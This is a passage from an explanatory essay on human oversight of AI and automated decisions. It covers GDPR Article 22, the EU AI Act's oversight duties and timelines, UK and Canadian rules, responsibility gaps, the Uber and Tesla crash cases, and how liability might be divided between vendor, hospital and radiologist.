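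People's freedom to act is better evidence of their part in a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially change a person's group. But the EDPS reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Where managers prohibited changes, the adviser's part in the decision was surely too small to count.

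SCHUFA could also apply to the hiring tool described earlier. If an outside firm supplied the suitability ratings and managers rejected nearly everyone with a low rating, the firm itself might be making the decision under Article 22.

For the CT tool, the signed report probably falls outside Article 22 if the radiologist actually reads the scan. The waiting list is a harder case, because nobody approves its order. The Court interprets "decision" broadly, so the order may count as one, though a hospital could argue that it isn't a decision about any particular patient. For a patient whose bleed the tool missed, a delay could be far more serious than a refused loan. If Article 22 applies, the hospital can't rely on every patient's consent, because some arrive unconscious. It would need a law that authorises the sorting and protects patients, or a person with real influence over the order.

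The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR along with changes to the AI Act. The AI Act changes took effect in July 2026, but the EU's legislators were still negotiating the GDPR amendments after that, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Meaningful, effective, and for what purpose

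The EDPS defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight, terms that lawmakers often use without explanation. Oversight is meaningful when it is more than a formality and the overseer's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions. It is effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm or promoting fairness. The EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so a court need not adopt either definition.

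Both definitions depend on results, so they are hard to tell apart and conflict with Article 22. Suppose a radiologist carefully reads every scan in a month when the tool makes no mistakes. The radiologist has improved nothing, so the oversight was not meaningful by the EDPS definition. It would almost certainly count under Article 22, because the radiologist could have changed any report and knew enough to do so. Similarly, if a manager often overrides a hiring tool out of prejudice, the manager has enough influence that the decision isn't solely automated, but the manager's decision may be worse than the tool's.

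Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends that the organisation presume "automation by default", which means overseeing the system as if it acted alone. This avoids the argument over what counts as a human decision. A hospital that followed this recommendation would monitor the CT tool's misses as closely as if no radiologist signed the reports.

The law also gives overseers different jobs. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein argues that legal regimes require a person as a "final decision-maker", a "system operator" or a "supply chain input", and objects to treating oversight as a single, generic safeguard. Each form creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the system, and spreads accountability differently.

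With the CT tool, the radiologist who signs a report resembles a final decision-maker, the role that matters most under Article 22. A safety officer who watches the tool and can switch it off is closer to a system operator. A radiologist at an outside company that checks the hospital's night-time scans might be described as "supply chain input", since the hospital buys that person's judgement as part of a service.

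Goldenfein argues that organisations use oversight rules as a management tool to balance compliance, efficiency and liability. These aims can conflict within one job, as when a hospital wants a radiologist's signature to satisfy the law, take as little time as possible and make the radiologist answerable for mistakes. Goldenfein also says that empirical studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight. That claim is too strong, given the pooled experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, but the argument about competing aims doesn't depend on it.

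### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must suit the level of risk, the system's autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out.

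Article 14 also lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The left-hand column of the table summarises the list. The other columns give examples for the CT tool, but the Act doesn't prescribe these features.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What the vendor could supply | What the hospital could arrange |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Error rates for scans taken after brain surgery; a warning about scans from an unfamiliar scanner | Training that includes real misses; a quick way to report faults |
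| Remain aware of automation bias | A setting that hides the markings until the radiologist records a first impression | Planted errors, with feedback on which ones the radiologist caught |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what a score of 90 percent means | A check that the score means the same on its own scanners |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the tool | A draft that radiologists can rewrite and a waiting list they can reorder | Enough time to do this, and no penalty for disagreeing with the tool |
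| Intervene, or stop the tool safely | A switch that returns the list to order of arrival | Someone on every shift with the authority to use it |

Under Article 26, a deployer such as a hospital must use the tool according to the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the tool works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use. It is otherwise free to organise its staff and resources. Providers and deployers that breach their duties can face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.

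Under these articles, the vendor has to make the five abilities in the table possible, and the hospital has to find and support people who can use them. Neither article imposes a duty on the radiologist personally. Radiologists still have professional duties under other law, but a hospital can't meet its own obligations just by telling them to be careful.

Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to require only measures that support the development of staff's AI literacy, and it does not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, so a hospital that gave radiologists overseeing such a system only a general introduction to AI could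 satisfy Article 4 and still breach Article 26. The EDPS recommends that training for overseers include examples of the system's failures, because research has found that experiencing failures during training can reduce automation bias.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition cameras. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. The EDPS calls this the "four-eyes principle" and says the two people can work in sequence, with the second reviewing the first one's decision, or in parallel, with neither knowing what the other decided. Working in parallel prevents the first judgement from influencing the second. The Act doesn't require a second reader for the CT tool.

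### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the oversight duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready. The new start date depends on why a system is classed as high-risk. It is earlier for systems with uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and later for products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

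| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to Annex III systems, including the hiring tool |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems under Annex I, including medical devices |
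| 2 August 2030 | Providers and deployers must comply for older systems intended for public authorities |

The CT tool is medical device software. Such software is high-risk under Annex I if an independent body has to assess it before it goes on sale, which EU medical device law usually requires for software that informs a diagnosis. The high-risk rules would then apply to the tool from 2 August 2028. But Annex III covers systems for emergency patient triage, and a tool that moves suspected bleeds up a waiting list arguably does that. Under the amendments, a system covered by both annexes goes through the assessment that product law requires. They don't specify which date applies, so a cautious vendor would prepare for the earlier Annex III date in December 2027.

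Many tools will remain exempt after these dates, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a vendor that lawfully sells one copy of the CT tool before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Hospitals that use them would also have no duties under Article 26, unless the 2030 deadline for public authorities applies. The exemption gives vendors a reason to sell early and to avoid redesigning a tool, even if a new display would help radiologists notice its errors.

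The Commission can also narrow the duties for products under Annex I where other safety law protects people equally well. That power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. The vendor of the CT tool might therefore follow medical device law instead on some points of design, but the hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers.

### Standards and guidelines still in preparation

Phrases such as "effectively overseen" leave much to interpretation, and the EU relies on technical standards to make them more precise. If a provider's system follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, the system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to develop standards for several areas, including human oversight.

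Work on the standards is well behind schedule. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was available, and the rest were still in development. That standard covers providers' quality management systems and is described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable on 14 October 2026.

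The standard on human oversight is still a draft. Its German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. The contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. These resemble Baum and Laux's asynchronous and synchronous modes, but none matches their anticipatory mode, in which people set limits beforehand. The draft also has clauses on reaction times, overload, and cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

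The final standard may appear without another vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the response to a draft's public enquiry is positive, the standards bodies can skip the formal vote and deal with comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, a hospital that pointed out a flaw in September 2026 might see it corrected only after the standard is published.

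The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the work of the standards bodies more open. Openness matters because the details of a standard may determine how well people can oversee the systems used to assess patients and job applicants.

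The European Commission is also writing guidelines, separate from the standards. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, should help settle questions such as whether the CT tool counts as emergency triage. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt them by the end of 2026. They will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

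The European Commission has yet to publish the guidelines that are more important for oversight. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announces further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. The amended Act requires these to cover both Article 14 and Article 26. The further guidelines matter most to deployers, because DIN says the draft oversight standard is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Hospitals that only use the CT tool will have to rely on the guidelines for advice on staffing.

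### The United Kingdom and Canada

The United Kingdom sets the test for human involvement in statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

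Article 22B restricts significant decisions that are fully automated and use sensitive data, such as health data. Most other automated decisions are now lawful if the organisation meets the requirements of Article 22C, which are to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The UK therefore relies more than the EU on correcting decisions afterwards, which helps only people who know how to object.

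Article 22D lets the government make regulations that specify when human involvement is or isn't meaningful. These could give organisations more certainty than the EU's "draws strongly" test, but they could also lower the standard, for instance by accepting a five-second check.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on AI and data protection that predates the new articles. It expects human reviewers to be actively involved and to have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. A radiologist who looks only at the regions the CT tool has highlighted would fail this standard but could pass Baum and Laux's test for complementary judgement.

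Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal government departments. It covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so a department can't avoid the directive by having an official sign off on a system's decisions. Before using a system, the department answers a questionnaire that assigns an impact level from I to IV. Level I decisions have minor effects that are easy to reverse, while level IV decisions have very serious and irreversible effects. A system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

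The directive also requires departments to test for unintended bias before launch, monitor results afterwards, publish their impact assessments and tell people how to challenge a decision. These duties are useful because a rule about who makes the final decision doesn't ensure that this person checks anything. The directive wouldn't apply to a CT tool in an ordinary Canadian hospital, since hospitals are mostly a provincial responsibility. If a hospital borrowed the approach, it would have to rate the report and the waiting list separately. A missed bleed can cause irreversible harm in either case, so a person would probably have to approve the order of the list too, which would use up much of the time the tool saves.

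### Does the AI Act require oversight that works?

Critics of the AI Act object that it requires providers to make oversight possible without requiring anyone to show that the oversight works. For example, a system must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not protect them from it. In the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, a warning that relying on the AI could lead to discrimination did not stop the AI from influencing participants' choices. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects the causes of automation bias where people use the system. A provider can't, for example, give a radiologist more time per scan.

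The Act requires providers to do more than add buttons and warnings. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and Article 9 requires providers to test that their systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A vendor that never tried out its display with radiologists would find it hard to show that they can oversee the system effectively. Providers must also describe in their technical documentation which oversight measures the system needs. The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so awareness alone is evidently not enough to meet the standard.

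This reply works better for the vendor than for the hospital. The vendor can test the CT tool with a group of radiologists before selling it, but those radiologists may be fresher, better trained or less busy than the ones on a night shift. Article 26 requires the hospital to appoint competent people and monitor the tool, but doesn't expressly require it to measure how many of the tool's errors those people catch. A hospital could have trained radiologists, complete logs and a working off switch without knowing whether its oversight prevents any harm. Green's demand for evidence before adoption would close this gap, but the Act doesn't require such evidence.

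The Commission could narrow the gap without new legislation, since it still has to write the guidelines on Article 26. It could explain in them that monitoring a high-risk system includes periodically testing its overseers, with planted errors or a sample of independently checked cases. The guidelines won't be binding, but a hospital that ignored this advice would have to explain how else it knew that its overseers had the "necessary competence". Small hospitals might have to pool their results or rely on a test the vendor organises across several sites.

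## Who is responsible when oversight fails

Suppose the CT tool misses a bleed, a tired radiologist signs the report, and the patient suffers brain damage. The vendor chose the alarm threshold, and the hospital decided how many scans one person would read that night. Each of the three can blame the others, and whether any of them is right depends partly on what "responsible" means.

### Four kinds of responsibility

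*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. The right-hand column applies them to the missed bleed.

| Kind | Meaning | The missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having a task or duty | The hospital gave the radiologist the job of checking the report |
| Causal | Having contributed to the outcome | The signature released the report, but the tool's miss and the workload contributed too |
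| Legal | Being liable to pay damages or face punishment | A court may order the hospital, the vendor or the radiologist to pay |
| Moral | Deserving praise or blame | This depends on what each of them knew, or should have known, and could have done |

A person whose job is to check something isn't automatically to blame when the check fails. Douer and Meyer explain that someone can hold the role but have little effect on the outcome. They may lack the authority to act, or the system may be too opaque for them to use any authority they have well. Even with full authority, they may rarely change anything because the machine or chance mostly determines the result. The law may still hold them fully liable.

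Liability and blame also serve different purposes. A court can make a hospital pay for an employee's mistake even if no manager did anything wrong, because the patient needs compensation and the hospital can insure itself. Blame is harder to justify, even when the patient's family wants someone to answer for the mistake.

### Responsibility gaps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Normally, an operator is responsible for misusing a machine and a manufacturer for making a faulty one. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could predict or control. Matthias concluded that it would then be unjust to hold either responsible. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

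In *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are several such gaps:

- A culpability gap exists when a system does wrongful harm and nobody deserves the blame.
- A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved can't understand or explain their own part in what happened.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens can't get an explanation of a decision by a public body.
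- An active responsibility gap exists when people who design or use a system don't know their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them.

A remedy for one gap may leave another open. An inquiry might establish that a manager was culpable for ignoring warnings about the CT tool, but the patient's family might still not learn why the tool missed the bleed.

Other philosophers deny that there is a culpability gap, or think it is rare. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) summarises an argument by Köhler and colleagues that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of cases. A vendor can predict that its tool will miss some bleeds, even if it can't predict which ones. A vendor that sells the tool without measuring how many it misses, or a hospital that uses it without monitoring the misses, is careless in the ordinary sense.

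This reply seems right for most harm from a CT tool, but it leaves some cases open. Suppose the vendor tested the tool properly, the hospital monitored it and the radiologist read the scan carefully, yet they still missed a faint bleed. Nobody was negligent. One could call this a responsibility gap, or an accident like those that happen with blood tests and X-rays. It is unclear how much the choice of label matters, since the patient needs compensation and an explanation either way.

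Those who believe in a responsibility gap and those who doubt it both have reason to want clear lines of control. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, believers accept that meaningful human control can prevent the gap, and sceptics accept that it can be hard to work out who is to blame when a complex system fails.

### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, people may blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. This can happen by accident or on purpose.

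*Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that when a human is in the loop, the public can trust that somebody has an incentive to avoid mistakes, because that person would bear the consequences. But the incentive doesn't improve safety if the person has no real means of preventing mistakes.

The best-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the last seconds before the crash from the official investigation.

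| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down |
| 5.6 | The car's software detects Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | The software classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | It first predicts a collision |
| 0.2 | It warns the driver |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the wheel |

The software could not classify a pedestrian who crossed the road away from a crossing. The driver had to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, because touching either would switch off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes before the crash without the driver needing to intervene.

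Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 they charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Chiodo and colleagues write that the law failed to hold the company accountable in any way. That is slightly overstated, since Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but only the driver received a criminal penalty.

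Vasquez was only partly a moral crumple zone, because the driver deserved some of the blame, though not all of it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The board also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Uber had made drivers watch a mostly reliable machine alone for long periods, which people are known to do badly.

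An article in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that the law can't make people intervene at the moment a system fails, because that is when they are least engaged, and that operators end up bearing the liability. This is a good argument against relying on drivers as the main safeguard, though it does less to excuse a driver who looks at a phone.

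### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer propose a way to measure causal responsibility. They look at how uncertain an outcome is, and how much of that uncertainty remains once the machine's part is known:

responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, and Y is everything the machine contributed. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals the sum of each possible result's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign of the total reversed. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0.

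Suppose the CT tool reports a bleed on half of a set of difficult scans. The radiologist departs from the tool 10 percent of the time, whichever answer it gives. The final reports are then also evenly split, so their total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the tool's answer is known, there is a 90 percent chance that the report agrees with it, which leaves:

H(Z | Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

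The radiologist's share is 0.469 ÷ 1, or about 47 percent. Even occasional departures make the reports much harder to predict, so a radiologist who changes one report in ten can still have a large share. The table gives the share for other rates of departure, with the outcomes still evenly split.

| How often the radiologist departs from the tool | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
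| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 47% |
| Always | 0% |

The lower rows are odd. A radiologist who ignores the scan and tosses a coin gets full responsibility. One who always reports the opposite of the tool's answer changes every report but gets no responsibility, because the tool's answer still predicts each report perfectly.

The formula gives random and reasoned departures from the tool the same weight. Suppose one radiologist departs from the tool only when it is wrong, which is 10 percent of the time, and another departs whenever they roll a 1 on a ten-sided die. Both have a 47 percent share of the responsibility. A third radiologist, who studies every scan and correctly agrees with an excellent tool each time, has a share of zero.

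Douer and Meyer's assumptions partly answer this objection. In their worked example, an autonomous weapon, the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and combines its classification with independent observations, and so disagrees with the machine only because of evidence. But a hospital that applied the formula to its logs couldn't assume this of its radiologists, so it would also need to know how often they were right when they disagreed with the machine.

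The model is more useful as a warning that an operator can have the final word on every decision and still have only a small share of the causal responsibility. If a machine is much better than its operator, a rational operator will nearly always follow it. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping humans in the loop can therefore be misleading. When a hospital buys a better tool, the radiologist's causal share may fall while their duties and liability stay the same. A large gap between that share and those duties and liability would be a sign of a moral crumple zone.

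In their weapon example, it makes no difference whether the operator must authorise each attack or can only stop it, because the operator can determine the outcome either way. The model doesn't cover an operator who is absent or inattentive, which is when Baum and Laux's distinction between approval and veto matters most. It also assumes the system's behaviour is stable over time.

The result is an average over many decisions, so it doesn't show who caused one missed bleed. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events, 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action alone could change the outcome. If a hospital committee votes two to one to keep a faulty tool, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1, because either could have changed the result by voting differently. If the committee votes three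 to zero, one other vote would have to change first, so each member has a responsibility of 1/2. This measure suits a small committee better than it suits a radiologist and a tool whose contributions depend on each other.

### Clear attribution or real influence

Chiodo and colleagues approach the problem through the system's design. They borrow from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute, and treat the person as an "oracle" that the machine consults. They sort designs into three types according to what the person's answers can change.

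| Design | What the person can do | A CT tool with this design |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the machine finish or stop it | The radiologist releases or blocks the tool's report |
| Endpoint action | Give one answer, which becomes the result | The tool offers several reports and the radiologist chooses one |
| Involved interaction | Give several answers along the way that can change the result | The tool asks about symptoms, past surgery and doubtful regions, and revises its reading each time |

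A question counts only if its answer could change the result. A radiologist who answered a dozen questions from a tool that didn't use the answers would still be doing trivial monitoring.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives people more influence and shows more of how the machine reached its result. But it makes responsibility harder to trace. If a radiologist chooses an incorrect report from a list, the record shows who chose it. If the radiologist instead answers twelve questions and the tool then misses a bleed, the record contains all the answers but may not show which of them mattered. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

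That claim seems too strong. If the hospital has kept the software version and the patient's data, it could rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the tool finds the bleed. This would often narrow the search for a cause, though it wouldn't always isolate one, because several answers may have misled the tool together.

Clear attribution can also be misleading. Under trivial monitoring, the person who released a report is easy to name but has the least influence over it.

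Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the formal categories leave out how people cope with a design. For example, 20 yes-or-no questions are in principle equivalent to one choice from a list of all the possible combinations of answers, but that list would have more than a million entries.

### How people assign blame

The public doesn't seem to care much about the difference between approval and veto. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two online experiments in which 780 people read about an AI triage system that wrongly gave low priority to a hospital patient, who died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital's board.

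In one experiment, 260 people read that the nurse was in the loop, on the loop or out of it. Ratings of the nurse were very similar for the first two arrangements but differed sharply when the nurse was out of the loop. In the other experiment, with 520 people, the system also either met or failed the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it failed them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but the nurse no less responsible. The increase was fairly small, accounting for roughly 2 to 3 percent of the variation in ratings.

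Overseers' own sense of responsibility can be just as unreliable. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always showed six possible actions, of which an AI system left six, four, two or one available. The AI always left the correct action available, except in the last situation, where every action led to a crash.

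Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The support improved accuracy only when it left participants one action, and so no real choice. Participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

The final crash shows that people can feel responsible for an outcome they could not control. No participant could have prevented it, whether they had six options or one. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices" to make overseers feel responsible. For example, if the CT tool offered a radiologist two reports that both left out the bleed, the radiologist might well feel guilty afterwards despite having had no correct option.

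Participants in the drone study also held the AI itself about as responsible as its developer. Most philosophers think that only people can be moral agents. An article on AIhub argues that describing AI as a moral agent helps people deflect responsibility. A company could benefit if the public blamed its software instead of its managers.

### Radiologists before mock juries

Several experiments have tested how jurors might judge a doctor who disagreed with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and decided whether the radiologist was liable.

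| What participants read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. Jurors judged the mistake much more harshly when an AI had found the bleed, and somewhat less harshly when the AI had also missed it, particularly if they knew that the AI was fallible.

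A follow-up study by the same group, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of reading matters. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleed. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag, 106 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9 percent) told that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

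Judging before seeing the AI's answer can make oversight more independent, so here the legal incentive favours good practice. But the lead researcher told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer. The second reading also did not help the patient in the story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

A more worrying problem is that liability gives radiologists a general incentive to agree with the AI. Suppose that only one in five of the tool's flags is a real bleed. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is then usually right, but only wrong dismissals lead to lawsuits, and the flag is on record. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. The law would in effect penalise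 the independent judgement that oversight depends on.

Outside radiology, the penalty for rejecting AI advice seems to depend on what the AI advised. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a 2021 experiment with American adults. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

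| AI's advice and doctor's decision | 1,202 US laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople | 248 German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. Whether doctors accepted or rejected non-standard advice made little difference, though the equivalence test treated differences up to a medium size as equivalent. Tacconelli and colleagues included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. The pattern therefore isn't limited to countries with lay juries.

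The average rating was above the midpoint in every case, so participants mostly considered even the decision to reject the advice reasonable. In all these experiments, people read a short summary and judged it alone. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, so the studies are better evidence about the direction of these effects than about how many real cases radiologists would lose.

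### A verdict that divided the fault

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and the maker of the system he was supposed to supervise. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

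The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was 42.6 million dollars. The jury also awarded 200 million dollars in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone. A party can therefore owe much more than its share of the fault suggests.

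The final sum is uncertain. Tesla says a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The plaintiffs say the limit is based on all of the compensation, including the driver's share, and so doesn't reduce the award.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber, a business lobby, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. It argued that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt non-standard safety features and that the punitive damages are excessive.

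The result looks much fairer to the driver than the Uber case, but the two courts decided different questions. A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, and can't find a driver 67 percent guilty and a company 33 percent, while a civil jury can divide fault that way. The jury's percentages are a judgement, and another jury might have reached different ones on the same evidence.

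### Dividing liability between vendor, hospital and radiologist

Traditional medical law puts liability mainly on clinicians, and many radiologists expect this to continue with AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent thought the radiologist would be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, and another 41 percent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

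Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing an approach from British asbestos cases. Workers who had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, and nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the worker's exposure during that employment. A court could similarly divide liability for a missed bleed according to how much each party had added to the risk.

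The main weakness of that rule is that victims lose part of their compensation if one of the responsible parties has gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed the rule for mesothelioma within months for this reason, and a victim can now claim the full amount from any responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. A patient with brain damage would face the same risk if the tool's vendor were a start-up that had failed. It would also be harder to estimate how much a threshold, a workload and a tired radiologist each contributed to the harm than to estimate asbestos exposure.

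Another approach is to make the vendor pay for harm from a defective tool, whether or not the vendor was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, does this and expressly covers software. It is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A vendor can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a radiologist was also at fault. But the patient still has to prove that the tool was defective, and a tool that misses a few bleeds within its stated error rate may not count as defective. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over faults by providers and users of AI, but the Commission withdrew it.

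The hospital could instead compensate the patient first and then recover money from the vendor if the tool was to blame. Employers in many countries already have to pay for their employees' negligence. The table compares these approaches for the missed bleed.

| Approach | Who pays the patient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's negligence | The radiologist, employer or insurer | Faults in the tool or the staffing may go unexamined |
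| Proportional shares | Each party, for its own share | Shares are hard to estimate, and the patient loses if one party can't pay |
| Product liability | The vendor | A miss may not amount to a defect |
| Hospital pays first | The hospital, which can then claim from the vendor | The vendor's contract may limit what the hospital can recover |

Having the hospital pay first seems best for the patient, who wouldn't need to work out which part of the arrangement had failed. It also gives the hospital a financial reason to staff oversight properly and to buy tools from vendors that accept some of the risk. A small hospital may have little power to negotiate such terms, so it would probably need the support of product liability law.

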